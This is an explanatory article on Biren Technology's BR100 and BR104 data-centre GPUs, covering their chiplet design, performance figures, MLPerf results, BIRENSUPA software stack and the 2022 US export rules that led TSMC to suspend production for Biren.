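# Biren's BR100 and BR104 GPUs and the loss of TSMC access

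## The two chips as Biren described them

Shanghai Biren Technology, founded in September 2019, is a Chinese company that designs processors for artificial intelligence. On 9 August 2022, it introduced its first chip, the BR100, and a smaller version, the BR104, as Wang and Fan reported in *Biren processor adds twist to chip tale* (2022). Both are meant for data centres, where companies train and run AI models. The chips that Biren now sells in volume are the BR106 and BR166, according to Biren Technology's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

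Biren has no factory, and *全球發售* (2025), the prospectus for its Hong Kong share listing, lists contract manufacturers among its main suppliers. Biren chose Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture the BR100 on its 7-nanometre process, which was mature by then. Biren's founder and chief executive, Zhang Wen, was a serial entrepreneur who raised around $800 million and hired people with long careers in graphics chips. According to The Next Platform, a trade publication on large computers, his co-founder Lingjie Xu had worked at NVIDIA, AMD, Samsung and Alibaba Cloud, and the chief technology officer, Mike Hong, had worked at the graphics firm S3 and Huawei's chip arm HiSilicon.

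Biren compared its chips with NVIDIA's A100, a 2020 product also from TSMC's 7-nanometre generation. Biren's launch charts labelled the rival only as an international vendor's flagship, but the trade-press report that the Chinese news site Huanqiu reprinted identified it as the A100. NVIDIA had already announced a successor, the H100, but was not yet selling it.

Biren calls its chips GPGPUs, or general-purpose graphics processing units. A graphics processing unit (GPU) draws images by doing the same small calculation on many pixels at once. A GPGPU uses the same parallel design for other computing. It suits neural networks because most of their computation is matrix multiplication. Matrices are large tables of numbers, and multiplying them breaks up into many multiplications and additions that can run at the same time.

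Chip makers rate these processors by operations per second, and the rating depends heavily on the number format. A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, uses 8 bits for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. BF16 keeps the 8-bit exponent but cuts the mantissa to 7 bits, so it covers the same range of sizes with far fewer digits. Neural networks mostly still work well with this lower precision, and a multiplier for shorter numbers takes up much less silicon. INT8, an 8-bit integer format, is useful for running trained models. TFLOPS are trillions of floating-point operations per second, and TOPS are trillions of integer operations per second. A thousand TFLOPS make one petaflops.

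Biren aimed for one petaflops in a 16-bit format. The Next Platform quotes Xu, who explained this target by saying that a chip due in 2022 should be about ten times as fast as the standard of 2019. The 1,024 TFLOPS that Biren later advertised is about eight times the 125 TFLOPS that NVIDIA's best GPU of 2019 reached in 16-bit matrix arithmetic.

### One tile, two products

Hong and Xu (2022) presented the design in *壁仞™ BR100 GPGPU* at Hot Chips 34, a conference for chip designers. The BR100 contains two identical compute tiles, each a single piece of silicon (a die), and the BR104 contains one. The BR100 has 1,074 mm² of silicon, 77 billion transistors and 64 GB of memory, and it draws at most 550 watts.

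A lithography machine prints a die's pattern in one exposure, so the die can be no larger than the area exposed. The A100, at 826 mm², is already near that limit, and a single die of 1,074 mm² would exceed it. Using two tiles avoids the limit and also wastes less silicon. Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, and each one spoils less good silicon when the dies are small, so the yield (the share of dies that work) rises as dies shrink. Biren also got two products while paying for only one tape-out, the costly step in which a finished design goes to the factory.

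Hong and Xu put the gain over a single-die design at 30 per cent in performance and 20 per cent in yield, but showed no calculation for either. The extra area alone would give about 30 per cent more performance, since 1,074 square millimetres is 1.3 times 826.

The BR100 uses CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"), TSMC's method of mounting compute tiles and memory side by side on one silicon base. The memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that sit closer to the processor than ordinary memory does and connect to it over thousands of short wires, far more than ordinary memory uses. Each tile has two stacks. A die-to-die link of 896 GB/s joins the tiles, which Biren intended to appear to software as a single GPU.

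The size of one tile is slightly unclear. Chips and Cheese's *Hot Chips 34*, an independent analysis of the slides, halves the published total to get 537 mm². ServeTheHome's *Biren BR100 GPU for Datacenter Compute and AI Workloads*, a report typed during the talk, quotes the speakers as giving 477 mm². Two tiles of that size would leave 120 mm² of the published total unexplained. The table below uses 537 mm².

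Most of the entries for the two Biren chips come from the company's specification sheets, which *China Creates Its Most Powerful General-Purpose GPU* (Mujtaba) reproduced at launch. The A100 entries are for the server-module version and come from NVIDIA's datasheet and its introduction to the architecture (NVIDIA, 2020).

| | BR100 | BR104 | A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Silicon area | 1,074 mm² | 537 mm² | 826 mm² |
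| Transistors | 77 billion | 38.5 billion | 54.2 billion |
| INT8 peak | 2,048 TOPS | 1,024 TOPS | 624 TOPS |
| BF16 peak | 1,024 TFLOPS | 512 TFLOPS | 312 TFLOPS |
| TF32+ (Biren) or TF32 (NVIDIA) peak | 512 TFLOPS | 256 TFLOPS | 156 TFLOPS |
| FP32 peak | 256 TFLOPS (matrix) | 128 TFLOPS (matrix) | 19.5 TFLOPS (vector) |
| Shared (L2) cache | 256 MB | 128 MB | 40 MB |
| Memory | 64 GB | 32 GB | 40 or 80 GB |
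| Memory bandwidth | 1,640 GB/s | 819 GB/s | 1,555 or 2,039 GB/s |
| Links to other GPUs | 512 GB/s | 192 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Link to host computer | 128 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 64 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 550 W | 300 W | 400 W |

The BR100's peak rate is 3.3 times the A100's in INT8, BF16 and the TF32 formats, which is the source of Biren's launch claim of more than three times the peak of the flagship then on sale. The table leaves out the A100's speedup for sparse networks. If two of every four values in a network's weights are zero, the A100's matrix engines can skip them and double their rate, to 624 TFLOPS in BF16. Biren's engines gain nothing from such sparsity, as Byrne and Demler point out in *Biren GPGPU Aims for the Clouds*, so the BR100's advantage falls to a factor of 1.6 for a network pruned this way.

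A BR100 draws 550 watts, while two BR104s would draw 600. The Next Platform infers that Biren clocks the BR100 a little lower. If so, the published peak performance figures do not reflect it, because the BR100's are all exactly double the BR104's.

### Inside a compute tile

A BR100 has 32 streaming processing clusters, 16 on each tile. Each cluster has 16 execution units and 8 MB of level-2 cache, fast on-chip memory for data the units will soon need again. That makes 512 execution units and 256 MB of cache in all. A program can group a cluster's units in fours, eights or sixteens, and the units in each group synchronize their threads.

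Each execution unit has 16 vector cores and one matrix engine, which Biren calls a T-core. The vector cores run general-purpose instructions, each core working on its own number, in FP32, FP16 and two integer formats. The matrix engine only multiplies and adds blocks of numbers. The vector cores send it work and perform the operations it cannot, such as the normalisation steps between a network's layers. The 16 matrix engines in a cluster can also work as one array, which Biren says is equivalent to a unit that multiplies 64-by-64 matrices. The chip can then use each number it fetches in many multiplications. At the launch, Hong put the gain in matrix efficiency at about 30 per cent.

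The matrix engines accept Biren's own TF32+ format. NVIDIA had introduced TF32 with the A100 to speed up programs written in FP32. TF32 keeps FP32's 8-bit exponent but only 10 bits of mantissa. TF32+ has 15 bits of mantissa, or 24 bits in total with the sign and exponent, which makes the steps between neighbouring numbers 32 times finer. According to Huanqiu, Hong argued that some customers would accept slower runs or buy more machines for a 0.1 per cent gain in accuracy. Biren could also reuse its BF16 multipliers, because a TF32+ mantissa is 16 bits long when the implicit leading digit is counted, twice the 8 bits of a BF16 mantissa. The chip switches to TF32+ automatically when a program declares its data as FP32 and calls Biren's matrix libraries.

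### Where the 1,024 TFLOPS come from

The headline number follows from the parts list. Hong and Xu describe each matrix engine as two groups of 8 × 8 dot products, every one of them eight elements long in BF16. A dot product multiplies two short lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the results, so eight elements cost eight multiplications and eight additions. Per engine and clock cycle:

2 groups × 64 dot products × 8 elements × 2 operations = 2,048 operations

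There are 512 engines. The slides omit the clock rate, but Chips and Cheese give it as 1 GHz, a billion cycles per second:

512 engines × 2,048 operations × 1 billion cycles ≈ 1,049 trillion operations per second

The throughput calculated from the architecture is consistent with the advertised 1,024 TFLOPS. It is 2 per cent higher, but a clock of 977 MHz could explain the difference, as could counting in units of 1,024 instead of 1,000.

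The same calculation for NVIDIA's A100 gives a clock of about 1.41 GHz. That chip has 108 processors, each doing 1,024 multiply-add pairs per cycle, for a total of 221,184 operations per cycle and 312 TFLOPS. The BR100 runs at a distinctly lower clock but does 4.7 times as much matrix arithmetic per cycle, because Biren devoted its transistors to matrix engines.

The BR100 has 512 × 16 = 8,192 vector cores. Each can do one FP32 multiplication and one FP32 addition per cycle, for a total of 16.4 TFLOPS at 1 GHz. Chips and Cheese also arrives at 16 TFLOPS and calls it weak for a chip of this class. Nvidia's A100 reaches 19.5 TFLOPS.

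The 256 TFLOPS that Biren advertised for FP32 must come from the matrix engines, not the vector cores. It is a quarter of the BF16 rate, and Byrne and Demler confirm that the matrix engines also accelerate FP32. HotHardware's *Chinese Chip Company Releases 77 Billion Transistor BR100 GPU To Rival NVIDIA* compared the 256 with 60 for the H100 and described the H100's figure as puny, but the 60 is a vector figure. The comparison is still fair for matrix multiplication in full FP32, because NVIDIA's matrix engines shorten FP32 inputs before multiplying them. Few people need full FP32 for this, since most developers train in shorter formats, as Byrne and Demler note. For FP32 code that is not matrix multiplication, the BR100's peak is a little below that of the older A100.

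### What the 2.3 TB/s measures

Under "Interconnections", Hong and Xu's specification slide lists eight BLinks and "2.3TB/s external I/O bandwidth". The bandwidth figure has caused more confusion than any other number on the slide. Mujtaba mistook it for the memory bandwidth, The Next Platform for the bandwidth of a network between GPUs, and HotHardware for the bandwidth of the connection to the host computer.

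The memory is the easiest to rule out. Chips and Cheese gives its bandwidth as 1.6 TB/s, and Biren's specification sheet lists 1.64 TB/s. Mujtaba printed that sheet below the mistaken sentence, and ZOMI repeats it in *壁仞芯片剖析*, a set of lecture slides on AI chips.

BLink is Biren's connection between separate GPUs. Each link carries 64 GB/s counting both directions, and a BR100 has eight, for a total of 512 GB/s. In Biren's server, seven of the links connect each BR100 directly to the seven others, and the eighth leads out of the server. (The BR104 has three links, enough to connect four cards directly to one another.) The connection to the host computer uses fifth-generation PCI Express, the standard slot for add-in cards, at 128 GB/s.

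Adding the three kinds of connection gives

1,640 + 512 + 128 = 2,280 GB/s

or 2.3 TB/s after rounding. Other combinations miss. Swapping the memory for the 896 GB/s link between the tiles gives 1.5 TB/s, and adding that link to all the rest gives 3.2. Biren never published a breakdown, so this remains an inference, but the fit is close and the word "external" makes sense if it means everything that leaves the compute tiles for somewhere other than the neighbouring tile. Without the memory the sum is 640 GB/s. That smaller total was the one that counted once US export rules came into it, and Biren later published a specification with fewer BLinks.

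### Weak points in the design

The BR100 has a lot of compute relative to its memory bandwidth. At its BF16 peak, it performs about 620 operations for every byte its memory can deliver, compared with 200 for the A100, or 150 for the A100 version with faster memory. If a BR100 fetched as much data per operation as an A100 does, most of its matrix engines would therefore be idle.

Biren relied on a cache more than six times the size of the A100's, and much of the architecture serves to keep data there. One mechanism stores a cluster's private data close to that cluster and broadcasts shared data, such as a network's weights, to many clusters at once. Another does simple sums inside the cache, so only the result has to be moved. A separate accelerator calculates memory addresses while the arithmetic continues. How well this works depends on how often requested data is already in the cache, which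 varies between programs.

Chips and Cheese think the link between the tiles could limit the cache's performance. When a program uses the 256 MB as one pool spread evenly over both tiles, half of all requests go to the other tile. The link carries 896 GB/s, which is enough for main memory traffic because half of 1,640 GB/s is 820. But a cache normally delivers several times the bandwidth of main memory, and half of that would exceed the link's capacity. Two clusters also share each stop on the network that runs across a tile, which designers usually allow only in processors that need modest bandwidth. Chips and Cheese suppose that Biren made the network's connections very wide to compensate.

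A GPU hides the delay of fetching data by switching to another thread whose data has already arrived, so holding more threads ready lets it hide longer delays. A BR100 execution unit holds 256 threads. The comparable part of an H100 holds 512, and that of AMD's MI250X, a rival chip for scientific computing, holds 640. Chips and Cheese guesses that Biren expected the cache to answer most requests, which would keep delays short and require fewer threads.

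The BR100 does not support FP64, the 64-bit format that many scientific simulations depend on, even though Biren talked about scientific computing as well as AI at the launch. It also lacks FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that NVIDIA added in the H100. Neither omission was a serious handicap for training neural networks in 2022.

Chips and Cheese worked from the slides and had no chip to test, so the bottleneck between the tiles is an unmeasured possibility. Biren's peak figures call for the same caution. They assume that every matrix engine is busy in every cycle, and how close a real program comes to them depends on the memory, the links and above all the software. The only performance result in the deck, an average of 2.6 times the A100's speed on five neural networks, is Biren's own, and it falls short of the 3.3 times that the peaks would suggest. Hong and Xu opened with a disclaimer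 that actual results "may differ materially" from the company's projections. When they spoke, according to Byrne and Demler, only the BR104 had reached lead customers. Samples of the BR100 were due in the last quarter of 2022.

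## Benchmark results and the BIRENSUPA software

### Biren's own comparison with the A100

The average of 2.6 comes from one bar chart in Hong and Xu's slides. The BR100 processed 2.5 times as much per second as the A100 on ResNet-50, which classifies images, and 2.8 times as much on BERT-Large, a 2018 language model that can answer questions about a text. The ratio was 2.7 on Tacotron2, part of a speech synthesiser; 2.4 on YOLO v5, which finds objects in pictures; and 2.6 on Transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

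The chart gives only speed ratios. It doesn't state whether the test was training or inference, which number format each chip used, the batch size, which version of the A100 Biren tested, how many chips were used, what software ran on each side or how accurate the outputs were. Any of these could change the result considerably. The A100's peak speed in TF32 is half its peak in BF16, so running it in TF32 and the BR100 in BF16 could overstate the BR100's relative speed by up to a factor of two. Huanqiu made a similar complaint at the launch, asking for clearer terms and hoping that Biren would enter the MLPerf benchmarks.

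The BR100's peak BF16 rate is 3.3 times the A100's. If both chips ran in the same format, the BR100's utilisation, meaning the share of its peak rate it achieved, was about 79 per cent of the A100's. This ratio doesn't determine either chip's actual utilisation, which could have been about 50 per cent for the A100 and 40 per cent for the BR100, or 30 per cent and 24 per cent.

The BR100 has about 1.05 times the memory bandwidth of the 40 GB A100 and 0.8 times that of the 80 GB version, so a network limited purely by memory bandwidth would run at about the same speed on the BR100 as on an A100. None of the five networks did, either because they needed a lot of arithmetic for each byte fetched or because Biren's large cache reduced how often they had to fetch data from memory.

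### The MLPerf results

MLPerf Inference is a set of tests for running trained networks, organised by the industry group MLCommons. Companies test their own machines under common rules, and other participants can review the results. Biren entered the BR104 in the round published on 8 September 2022, a month after the launch. *Nvidia, Qualcomm Shine in MLPerf Inference; Intel’s Sapphire Rapids Makes an Appearance* (Russell, 2022) reprinted the company's statement that one machine with eight BR104 cards reached at least 424,600 images per second on ResNet-50 and 22,100 samples per second on BERT-Large.

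Both results belong to the closed division for data centres, where everyone must run mathematically equivalent networks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia H100 'Hopper' Benchmark Results Published*. The rules also forbid pruning, so the A100 could not use its speedup for sparse networks. Both results are "offline", so the machine receives all its inputs at the start and only total throughput counts. In the other data-centre mode, "server", requests arrive at random and the machine must answer nearly all of them within a time limit. The limit for ResNet-50 is 15 milliseconds, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference*, which describes a later version of the suite.

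Lenovo's *Marching on with MLPerf Breaking Some Records While Attempting New Ones* (2022) has A100 results from the same round for both the plug-in card and the more powerful server module. Russell also reprints a result for Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100, a small low-power chip.

| Chip | Number in machine | ResNet-50 offline, images/s | Per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BR104 | 8 | 424,600 | 53,100 |
| A100 card, 80 GB | 8 | 318,162 | 39,800 |
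| A100 module, 80 GB | 4 | 174,180 | 43,500 |
| Cloud AI 100 | 18 | 428,000 | 23,800 |

A BR104 was thus 1.33 times as fast as an A100 card and 1.22 times as fast as an A100 module.

BERT is harder to compare because Biren entered it at the stricter of two accuracy targets, 99.9 per cent of the FP32 original's accuracy, for which Lenovo published no A100 figure. The A100's speed can be estimated from the previous round, in spring 2022. Microsoft's *Azure delivers strong MLPerf inferencing v2.0 results from 1 to 8 GPUs* reports at least 27,500 samples per second for eight A100 modules at the looser 99 per cent target. The stricter target roughly halves the speed. NVIDIA explains that it required 16-bit arithmetic until the H100 introduced FP8, and the A100's 16-bit peak is half its INT8 peak. In the ASUS results that IT Voice printed, one server's speed fell from 6,896 samples per second at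 the looser target to 3,383 at the stricter one. Applying the same drop to Microsoft's machine gives about 13,500, and Biren's 22,100 is 1.6 times that. NVIDIA's software may have improved between the two rounds, which would shrink the lead somewhat.

So Biren's statement that the BR104 beat the A100 holds up, at least offline. Gwennap, in *Hopper, Startups Debut MLPerf Scores*, reached the same verdict on both models and called the BR104 the only chip apart from the H100 to outperform the A100. The Decoder's *MLPerf* instead reports that the A100 kept its lead over every other maker's chips except Qualcomm's. But a single Qualcomm chip is far slower than a single A100, and Qualcomm's 428,000 images per second came from a machine with 18 chips. In a comparison of whole machines, Biren's eight cards also beat Lenovo's eight A100s. The Decoder names Biren among the participants but gives none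 of its scores.

Gwennap adds that the BR104, at 300 watts, used less power than either NVIDIA chip. This is true of the A100 module, which draws up to 400 watts, but NVIDIA's datasheet also rates the 80 GB card at 300 watts. The BR104 was faster than that card at the same rated power.

These results can also be used to check Biren's other numbers. According to Huanqiu, Biren said at the launch that the BR104 was 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as the A100, in both peak rates and benchmarks. The ResNet-50 result is below that range, and the BERT estimate is at the top of it. Biren's chart puts the BR100 at 2.5 times the A100 on ResNet-50, which is within the 2.4 to 2.7 times that two BR104s would achieve together. The chart's figure is therefore plausible if it is for inference. However, ResNet-50 is easy to split across the BR100's two tiles, because each tile can hold a full copy of the small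 network in its cache and classify its own images, with little traffic between them.

The BR104's peak throughput is 1.64 times the A100's in both INT8 and BF16. Relative to peak, its ResNet-50 throughput was 74 to 81 per cent of the A100's, assuming both ran in INT8. This is close to the 79 per cent in Biren's chart for the BR100. The BR104 has only one tile, so a slow link between tiles cannot explain its shortfall and need not explain the BR100's. Immature software or the tile's design could explain both.

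Biren chose which parts of the benchmark to compete on. Its statement gives no results for server mode, in which chips usually run slower. Lenovo's four A100 modules, for example, dropped 14 per cent on ResNet-50 in that mode, to 150,027 images per second. Biren also entered only two of the benchmark's models, while NVIDIA ran them all. It left out DLRM, which recommends products or advertisements. Such networks spend much of their time looking up entries in very large tables. A DLRM result would have tested the special accelerator Hong and Xu had presented for these lookups, which combines the entries in the cache before sending them on.

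The round included none of the large text-generating models now common in data centres. To generate text, a chip must reread the model's weights from memory for each word or part of a word, so memory bandwidth limits its speed unless it serves many users at once. The BR104 has about half the memory bandwidth of the slower version of the A100, so its lead on ResNet-50 and BERT would probably not carry over to text generation.

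The H100 debuted in the same round and was up to 4.5 times as fast as the A100. ServeTheHome's *MLPerf Inference v2.1 Results with Lots of New AI Hardware* placed the BR104 between the two NVIDIA chips. Tom's Hardware calculated that a BR100 twice as fast as the BR104 would beat the H100 at classifying images, but nobody entered a BR100.

The nearest thing to an outside test came from Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Biren's eight cards ran in an Inspur server, and Inspur submitted its own results for the same server model with four BR104s. In its statement, Inspur called the performance "very good" but gave no figures. It was also a potential seller of such machines. No independent speed test of the BR100 or Biren's later chips has surfaced.

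### What BIRENSUPA consists of

Benchmark results depend on software as much as on hardware. NVIDIA reports that merging four steps of the calculation into one in its BERT program roughly doubled the speed of the whole network. According to The Decoder, better software had made the A100 six times as fast in MLPerf as it was in its first entry. Biren had to build all such software from scratch, and the result is BIRENSUPA.

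Hong and Xu draw BIRENSUPA as a stack of layers. The lowest is the driver, which has two parts. One runs in the operating system and controls access to the card, and the other runs inside each program and prepares commands. The driver also handles virtualization, which splits one BR100 among up to eight users. Firmware runs on the card itself.

The programming model, an extension of C++, sits above the driver. A programmer describes what one thread does, and the chip runs thousands of copies on different data. A runtime library reserves memory, copies data and starts programs on the GPU. ZOMI names the compiler, BRCC, which translates the C++ into the chip's own instructions, and lists a library of ready-made neural-network operations and another for communication between cards. The software also includes tools for managing cards and finding the slow parts of a program.

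Most AI developers never work directly with these layers. They write in a framework such as PyTorch, which offers operations like matrix multiplication as single Python commands. Biren connects the frameworks to its libraries, and a separate engine, suInfer, runs trained networks.

### One operation on its way to the chip

Suppose a PyTorch program multiplies two BF16 matrices and then applies ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero.

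1. The program loads torch_supa, Biren's extension to PyTorch, and places both matrices in the card's memory.
2. PyTorch sees that the matrices are on a Biren device and passes the multiplication to the code that torch_supa has registered for it.
3. Biren's library picks a kernel, a small program for the GPU, that suits the format and size of the matrices.
4. The runtime puts the kernel in a queue, and the Python program carries on without waiting. The driver turns the queue into commands for the card.
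5. The chip divides the result into blocks and shares them out among its execution units. In each unit, an accelerator works out where the inputs are and fetches them, and the vector cores set the matrix engine to work on them.
6. The vector cores apply ReLU and write the finished block to memory.

Steps 2 to 4 follow the usual pattern for a GPU in PyTorch, and the last two follow Hong and Xu's description of the hardware.

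In the simplest version, multiplication and ReLU are two kernels. The first writes the intermediate result to memory, and the second reads it back. Biren designed a way for the BR100 to avoid this. On most GPUs, the groups of threads in one execution unit run the same code, and each uses its own share of the registers, the unit's small and very fast working memory. On a BR100, the groups can run different code and pass data to one another through the 40 KB of registers, so one group can apply ReLU to numbers that another has just produced. Someone still has to write a separate kernel to do this for each combination of operations that matters.

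### Why CUDA code is hard to move

NVIDIA's counterpart to BIRENSUPA is CUDA, and most AI software was written for it first. A compiled CUDA program contains instructions for NVIDIA's chips and will not run on Biren's. To port it, developers must recompile the source and replace each call to NVIDIA's libraries with a substitute that gives the same answers. Hand-written kernels take the most work to port. Programmers tuned them to the size of NVIDIA's caches and the shape of its matrix engines, so a direct translation may run correctly but slowly. Even NVIDIA had to develop new kernels to take full advantage of the H100.

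ZOMI says Biren's GPU-like design allows a style of programming similar to CUDA's. This makes it easier for someone who knows CUDA to rewrite code for Biren's chips, though they still have to rewrite it. ZOMI also asks students why AMD, Apple and Google have not made their chips compatible with CUDA, and whether NVIDIA's patents are the reason.

The public code shows compatibility at the higher level of PyTorch. In 2026, DeepSpeed, an open-source library for training large models on many GPUs, accepted a contribution that makes Biren's GPUs its ninth supported type of processor. According to the description of DeepSpeed's *Add Biren SUPA accelerator support*, torch_supa stands in for torch.cuda, the part of PyTorch that controls NVIDIA GPUs. A script that requests an NVIDIA GPU can then use a Biren one without changes. DeepSpeed has to check for Biren's software first, because otherwise it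 would identify the card as NVIDIA's. This compatibility covers only code that goes through PyTorch, so a project with its own CUDA kernels still needs new ones.

The DeepSpeed code is better evidence than a brochure's list of supported software because anyone can read it. It declares support for FP32, FP16 and BF16, and for Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels in Python that is less tied to NVIDIA than CUDA is. The fast kernels come in a separate package from Biren. Without that package, the routines that update a model's weights during training use ordinary PyTorch commands, which give equivalent results, but the special routines for inference and for compressing numbers stop with an error. DeepSpeed skips the Biren tests on machines that have no Biren card, so a pass on such a machine doesn't test the hardware. The contribution includes no speed measurements and does not name a chip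 model.

Biren has also worked with Chinese frameworks. In June 2022, two months before the launch, it joined the community around MindSpore, Huawei's open-source framework (MindSpore, 2022), though membership alone does not mean that a network will run on a Biren card. Baidu's framework, PaddlePaddle, has gone further by publishing code for a Biren version and instructions for building it, but the first step is to get a software image from Biren.

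Training a large model takes many GPUs, which must constantly exchange results. DeepSpeed handles this exchange on Biren cards through Biren's communication library, BCCL, while NVIDIA's GPUs normally use NVIDIA's own library, so a data centre with several brands of GPU cannot simply combine them. In 2024 Biren announced HGCT, a system for training one model across GPUs of different brands. Such a system has to carry data between the brands and give slower chips less work so that faster ones don't wait for them at every step. The DeepSpeed contribution does not cover mixed clusters, so outsiders cannot use it to check Biren's claims about HGCT.

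## The US rules, the reduced specification and the halt at TSMC

Biren planned to send out samples of the BR100 in the last quarter of 2022. On 7 October, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the US Commerce Department's export controls, released new limits on the AI chips that companies may supply to China. The limits took effect on 21 October. According to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), they were meant to restrict China's access to advanced computing for its military, including nuclear weapons development, and for surveillance.

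### How the rule reached a chip made in Taiwan

A BR100 shipped from TSMC in Taiwan to Biren in Shanghai never enters the United States, and neither company is American. BIS reached such chips through a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. The version for advanced computing has three conditions. The chip must be the direct product of certain US software or technology, or come from a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. The chip must also reach the performance limits, and the supplier must know that it is going to China, either on its own or inside another product.

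A 7-nanometre chip would almost certainly meet the first condition, because designers rely on American software and factories rely on American machines. If a chip meets all three conditions, its supplier needs a US licence, and BIS reviews most applications with a presumption of denial.

Under the same rule, a Chinese company that had used American software to develop such a chip also needed a licence to export the technology for producing it. BIS advised foreign recipients to check that the sender had a licence, because US law barred them from proceeding without one. Biren therefore needed permission to send TSMC the design of any chip above the limits, and TSMC needed permission to send Biren the finished chips.

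### The two limits

The rule covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. One was a processing performance of 4,800, calculated by multiplying the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers. This makes rates for different number formats comparable. For example, 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both come to 4,800.

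The other was a transfer rate of 600 GB/s, counting both directions, between the chip and all other integrated circuits except volatile memories. High-bandwidth memory is volatile (it loses its contents without power), so the BR100's memory bandwidth did not count toward the 600 GB/s.

BIS uses the highest figures the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so nobody has to test the chip. If a chip supports several number formats, BIS counts the one with the highest score. If the chip runs sparse networks faster, BIS uses the rate without that speedup, which halves the A100's score.

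| | A100 | BR100, eight BLinks | BR100, seven BLinks | BR104 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 peak × 8 bits | 4,992 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| BF16 peak × 16 bits | 4,992 | 16,384 | 16,384 | 8,192 |
| Links to other GPUs | 600 GB/s | 512 GB/s | 448 GB/s | 192 GB/s |
| Link to host computer | 64 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 128 GB/s | 128 GB/s |
| Transfer rate | 664 GB/s | 640 GB/s | 576 GB/s | 320 GB/s |
| Reaches both limits | Yes | Yes | No | No |

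The A100 is only 4 per cent above the performance limit, and its links to other GPUs alone equal the transfer limit, so BIS evidently set the limits just below NVIDIA's chip. The BR100 had 3.4 times the processing performance that the rule allowed, but its transfer rate was only 40 GB/s over the limit, less than the capacity of one BLink.

Sources differ on how many links the BR104 has. The table uses three, the number on Biren's specification sheet. SemiAnalysis' *How China's Biren Is Attempting To Evade US Sanctions*, an article in a chip industry newsletter, gives each tile 256 GB/s, or four links, half as many as the BR100 has. The tile may have a fourth link that the card doesn't use. With four links, the BR104's total would be 384 GB/s, still far below 600 GB/s.

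Some press reports confused the chip limits with a separate rule on supercomputers. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to China's GPU Specialist, Biren* applied the 600 GB/s transfer-rate threshold to whole machines and omitted the 4,800 performance threshold. The official text applies the 600 GB/s threshold to the chip and defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops in FP64 or 200 in FP32 within 41,600 cubic feet. BIS also required a licence for many foreign-made parts if the supplier knew that they would go into such a machine in China, regardless of each chip's transfer rate. At the 128 TFLOPS that Biren advertised for the BR104 in FP32, 1,563 cards would reach the FP32 threshold, so even the smaller chip could still fall under the 2022 rules in some uses.

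### One BLink fewer

SemiAnalysis reported that Biren had changed the BR100's specification on its website from eight BLinks to seven. TechNode's *Alibaba and Biren slow chip performance to bypass US sanctions* (2022), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports a corresponding drop in transfer rate from 640 to 576 GB/s. Jon Peddie Research's *China's Biren to feel the heat of US sanctions* also describes a reduced specification, but its wording is so close to SemiAnalysis' that it hardly counts as separate confirmation.

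The change did not affect the chip's arithmetic and had little effect inside a server, where seven links are enough. Without the eighth link, though, data for a GPU in another server would have to take a slower route, presumably through the host computer. Before the rules came out, a Biren employee had told SemiAnalysis that the company planned to use all eight.

Because BIS relies on the manufacturer's figures, a new specification sheet could make a legal difference, but it did not settle the matter. The limit applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the transfer rate, so a link that software could switch back on would presumably still count. Biren had already published the higher figure at Hot Chips and elsewhere. SemiAnalysis doubted that US officials could verify that a company had disabled part of a chip.

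The Financial Times, citing six people, described redesign work, not just an edited specification. An unnamed Biren engineer told the paper that the company had started to redesign its chips and hoped that TSMC would make them. Alibaba's chip unit was studying a similar change to a 5-nanometre chip, and a source expected the change to take months and cost more than $10 million. There is no public evidence that a redesigned BR100 ever went into production.

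### Whether the link between the tiles counts

The same engineer said "there are several ways" to calculate the transfer rate. One would be to leave out the connection to the host computer, which puts the BR100 at 512 GB/s even with all eight BLinks. That is hard to reconcile with the official text, which covers "all inputs and outputs" to other integrated circuits, because the host's processor is an integrated circuit.

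The rule is less clear about the die-to-die link. The limit applied to an "integrated circuit", and SemiAnalysis pointed out that BIS had not specified whether this meant a finished package or each die inside it. If it means the package, the 896 GB/s between the two tiles is internal and does not count, so the seven-link BR100 stays at 576 GB/s. If it means the die, that traffic counts because each tile is a separate integrated circuit. One tile then has 896 + 256 = 1,152 GB/s before any connection to the host, and removing a BLink from the package does not bring the BR100 under the limit.

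The BR104 raises the same problem because its single tile still carries the circuits for a die-to-die link, with nothing to connect to. SemiAnalysis found no guidance on inactive parts of a chip and argued that the US should restrict the BR104 as well. The rule applies the same limits to wafers whose function is fixed as to finished chips. This lends some support to counting by the die but leaves unclear how to count an unconnected link.

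### The halt at TSMC

On 21 October, the day the limits took effect, Bloomberg's *China chip start-up shows key gap in Biden export curbs* reported that Biren had studied the rules and concluded that it could keep using TSMC because its products' specifications did not meet the criteria. The BR104's figures support this conclusion, at least when counted per package, but the BR100's do so only with seven BLinks or with the host connection left out.

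Within days, however, Bloomberg's *TSMC Suspends Work for Chinese Chip Startup Amid US Curbs* (2022), dated 25 October in one reprint, reported that TSMC had suspended production for Biren. Its only source, an unnamed person, said TSMC had not yet decided whether Biren's chips reached the US limits and was stopping supplies for the time being. The source linked the decision to public information that Biren's products outperformed the A100.

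The BR104 had outperformed an A100 in MLPerf a month earlier, but the rule did not restrict chips on that basis, and the BR104's transfer rate was about half the limit. However, TSMC would have been the supplier under US law, and it had more to lose from misjudging whether the rule applied than from a delay. Tom's Hardware says TSMC's lawyers reportedly advised the suspension while they assessed the rules, but cautions that the information was unofficial.

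Very little is on the record. A TSMC representative told Bloomberg that the company complied with all relevant rules, but declined to say more and neither confirmed nor denied a halt. Earlier in October, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, had said on an earnings call that the company would "continue to serve all customers around the world". The Commerce Department would not comment on individual companies. Bloomberg tried to contact Biren outside business hours but could not reach it.

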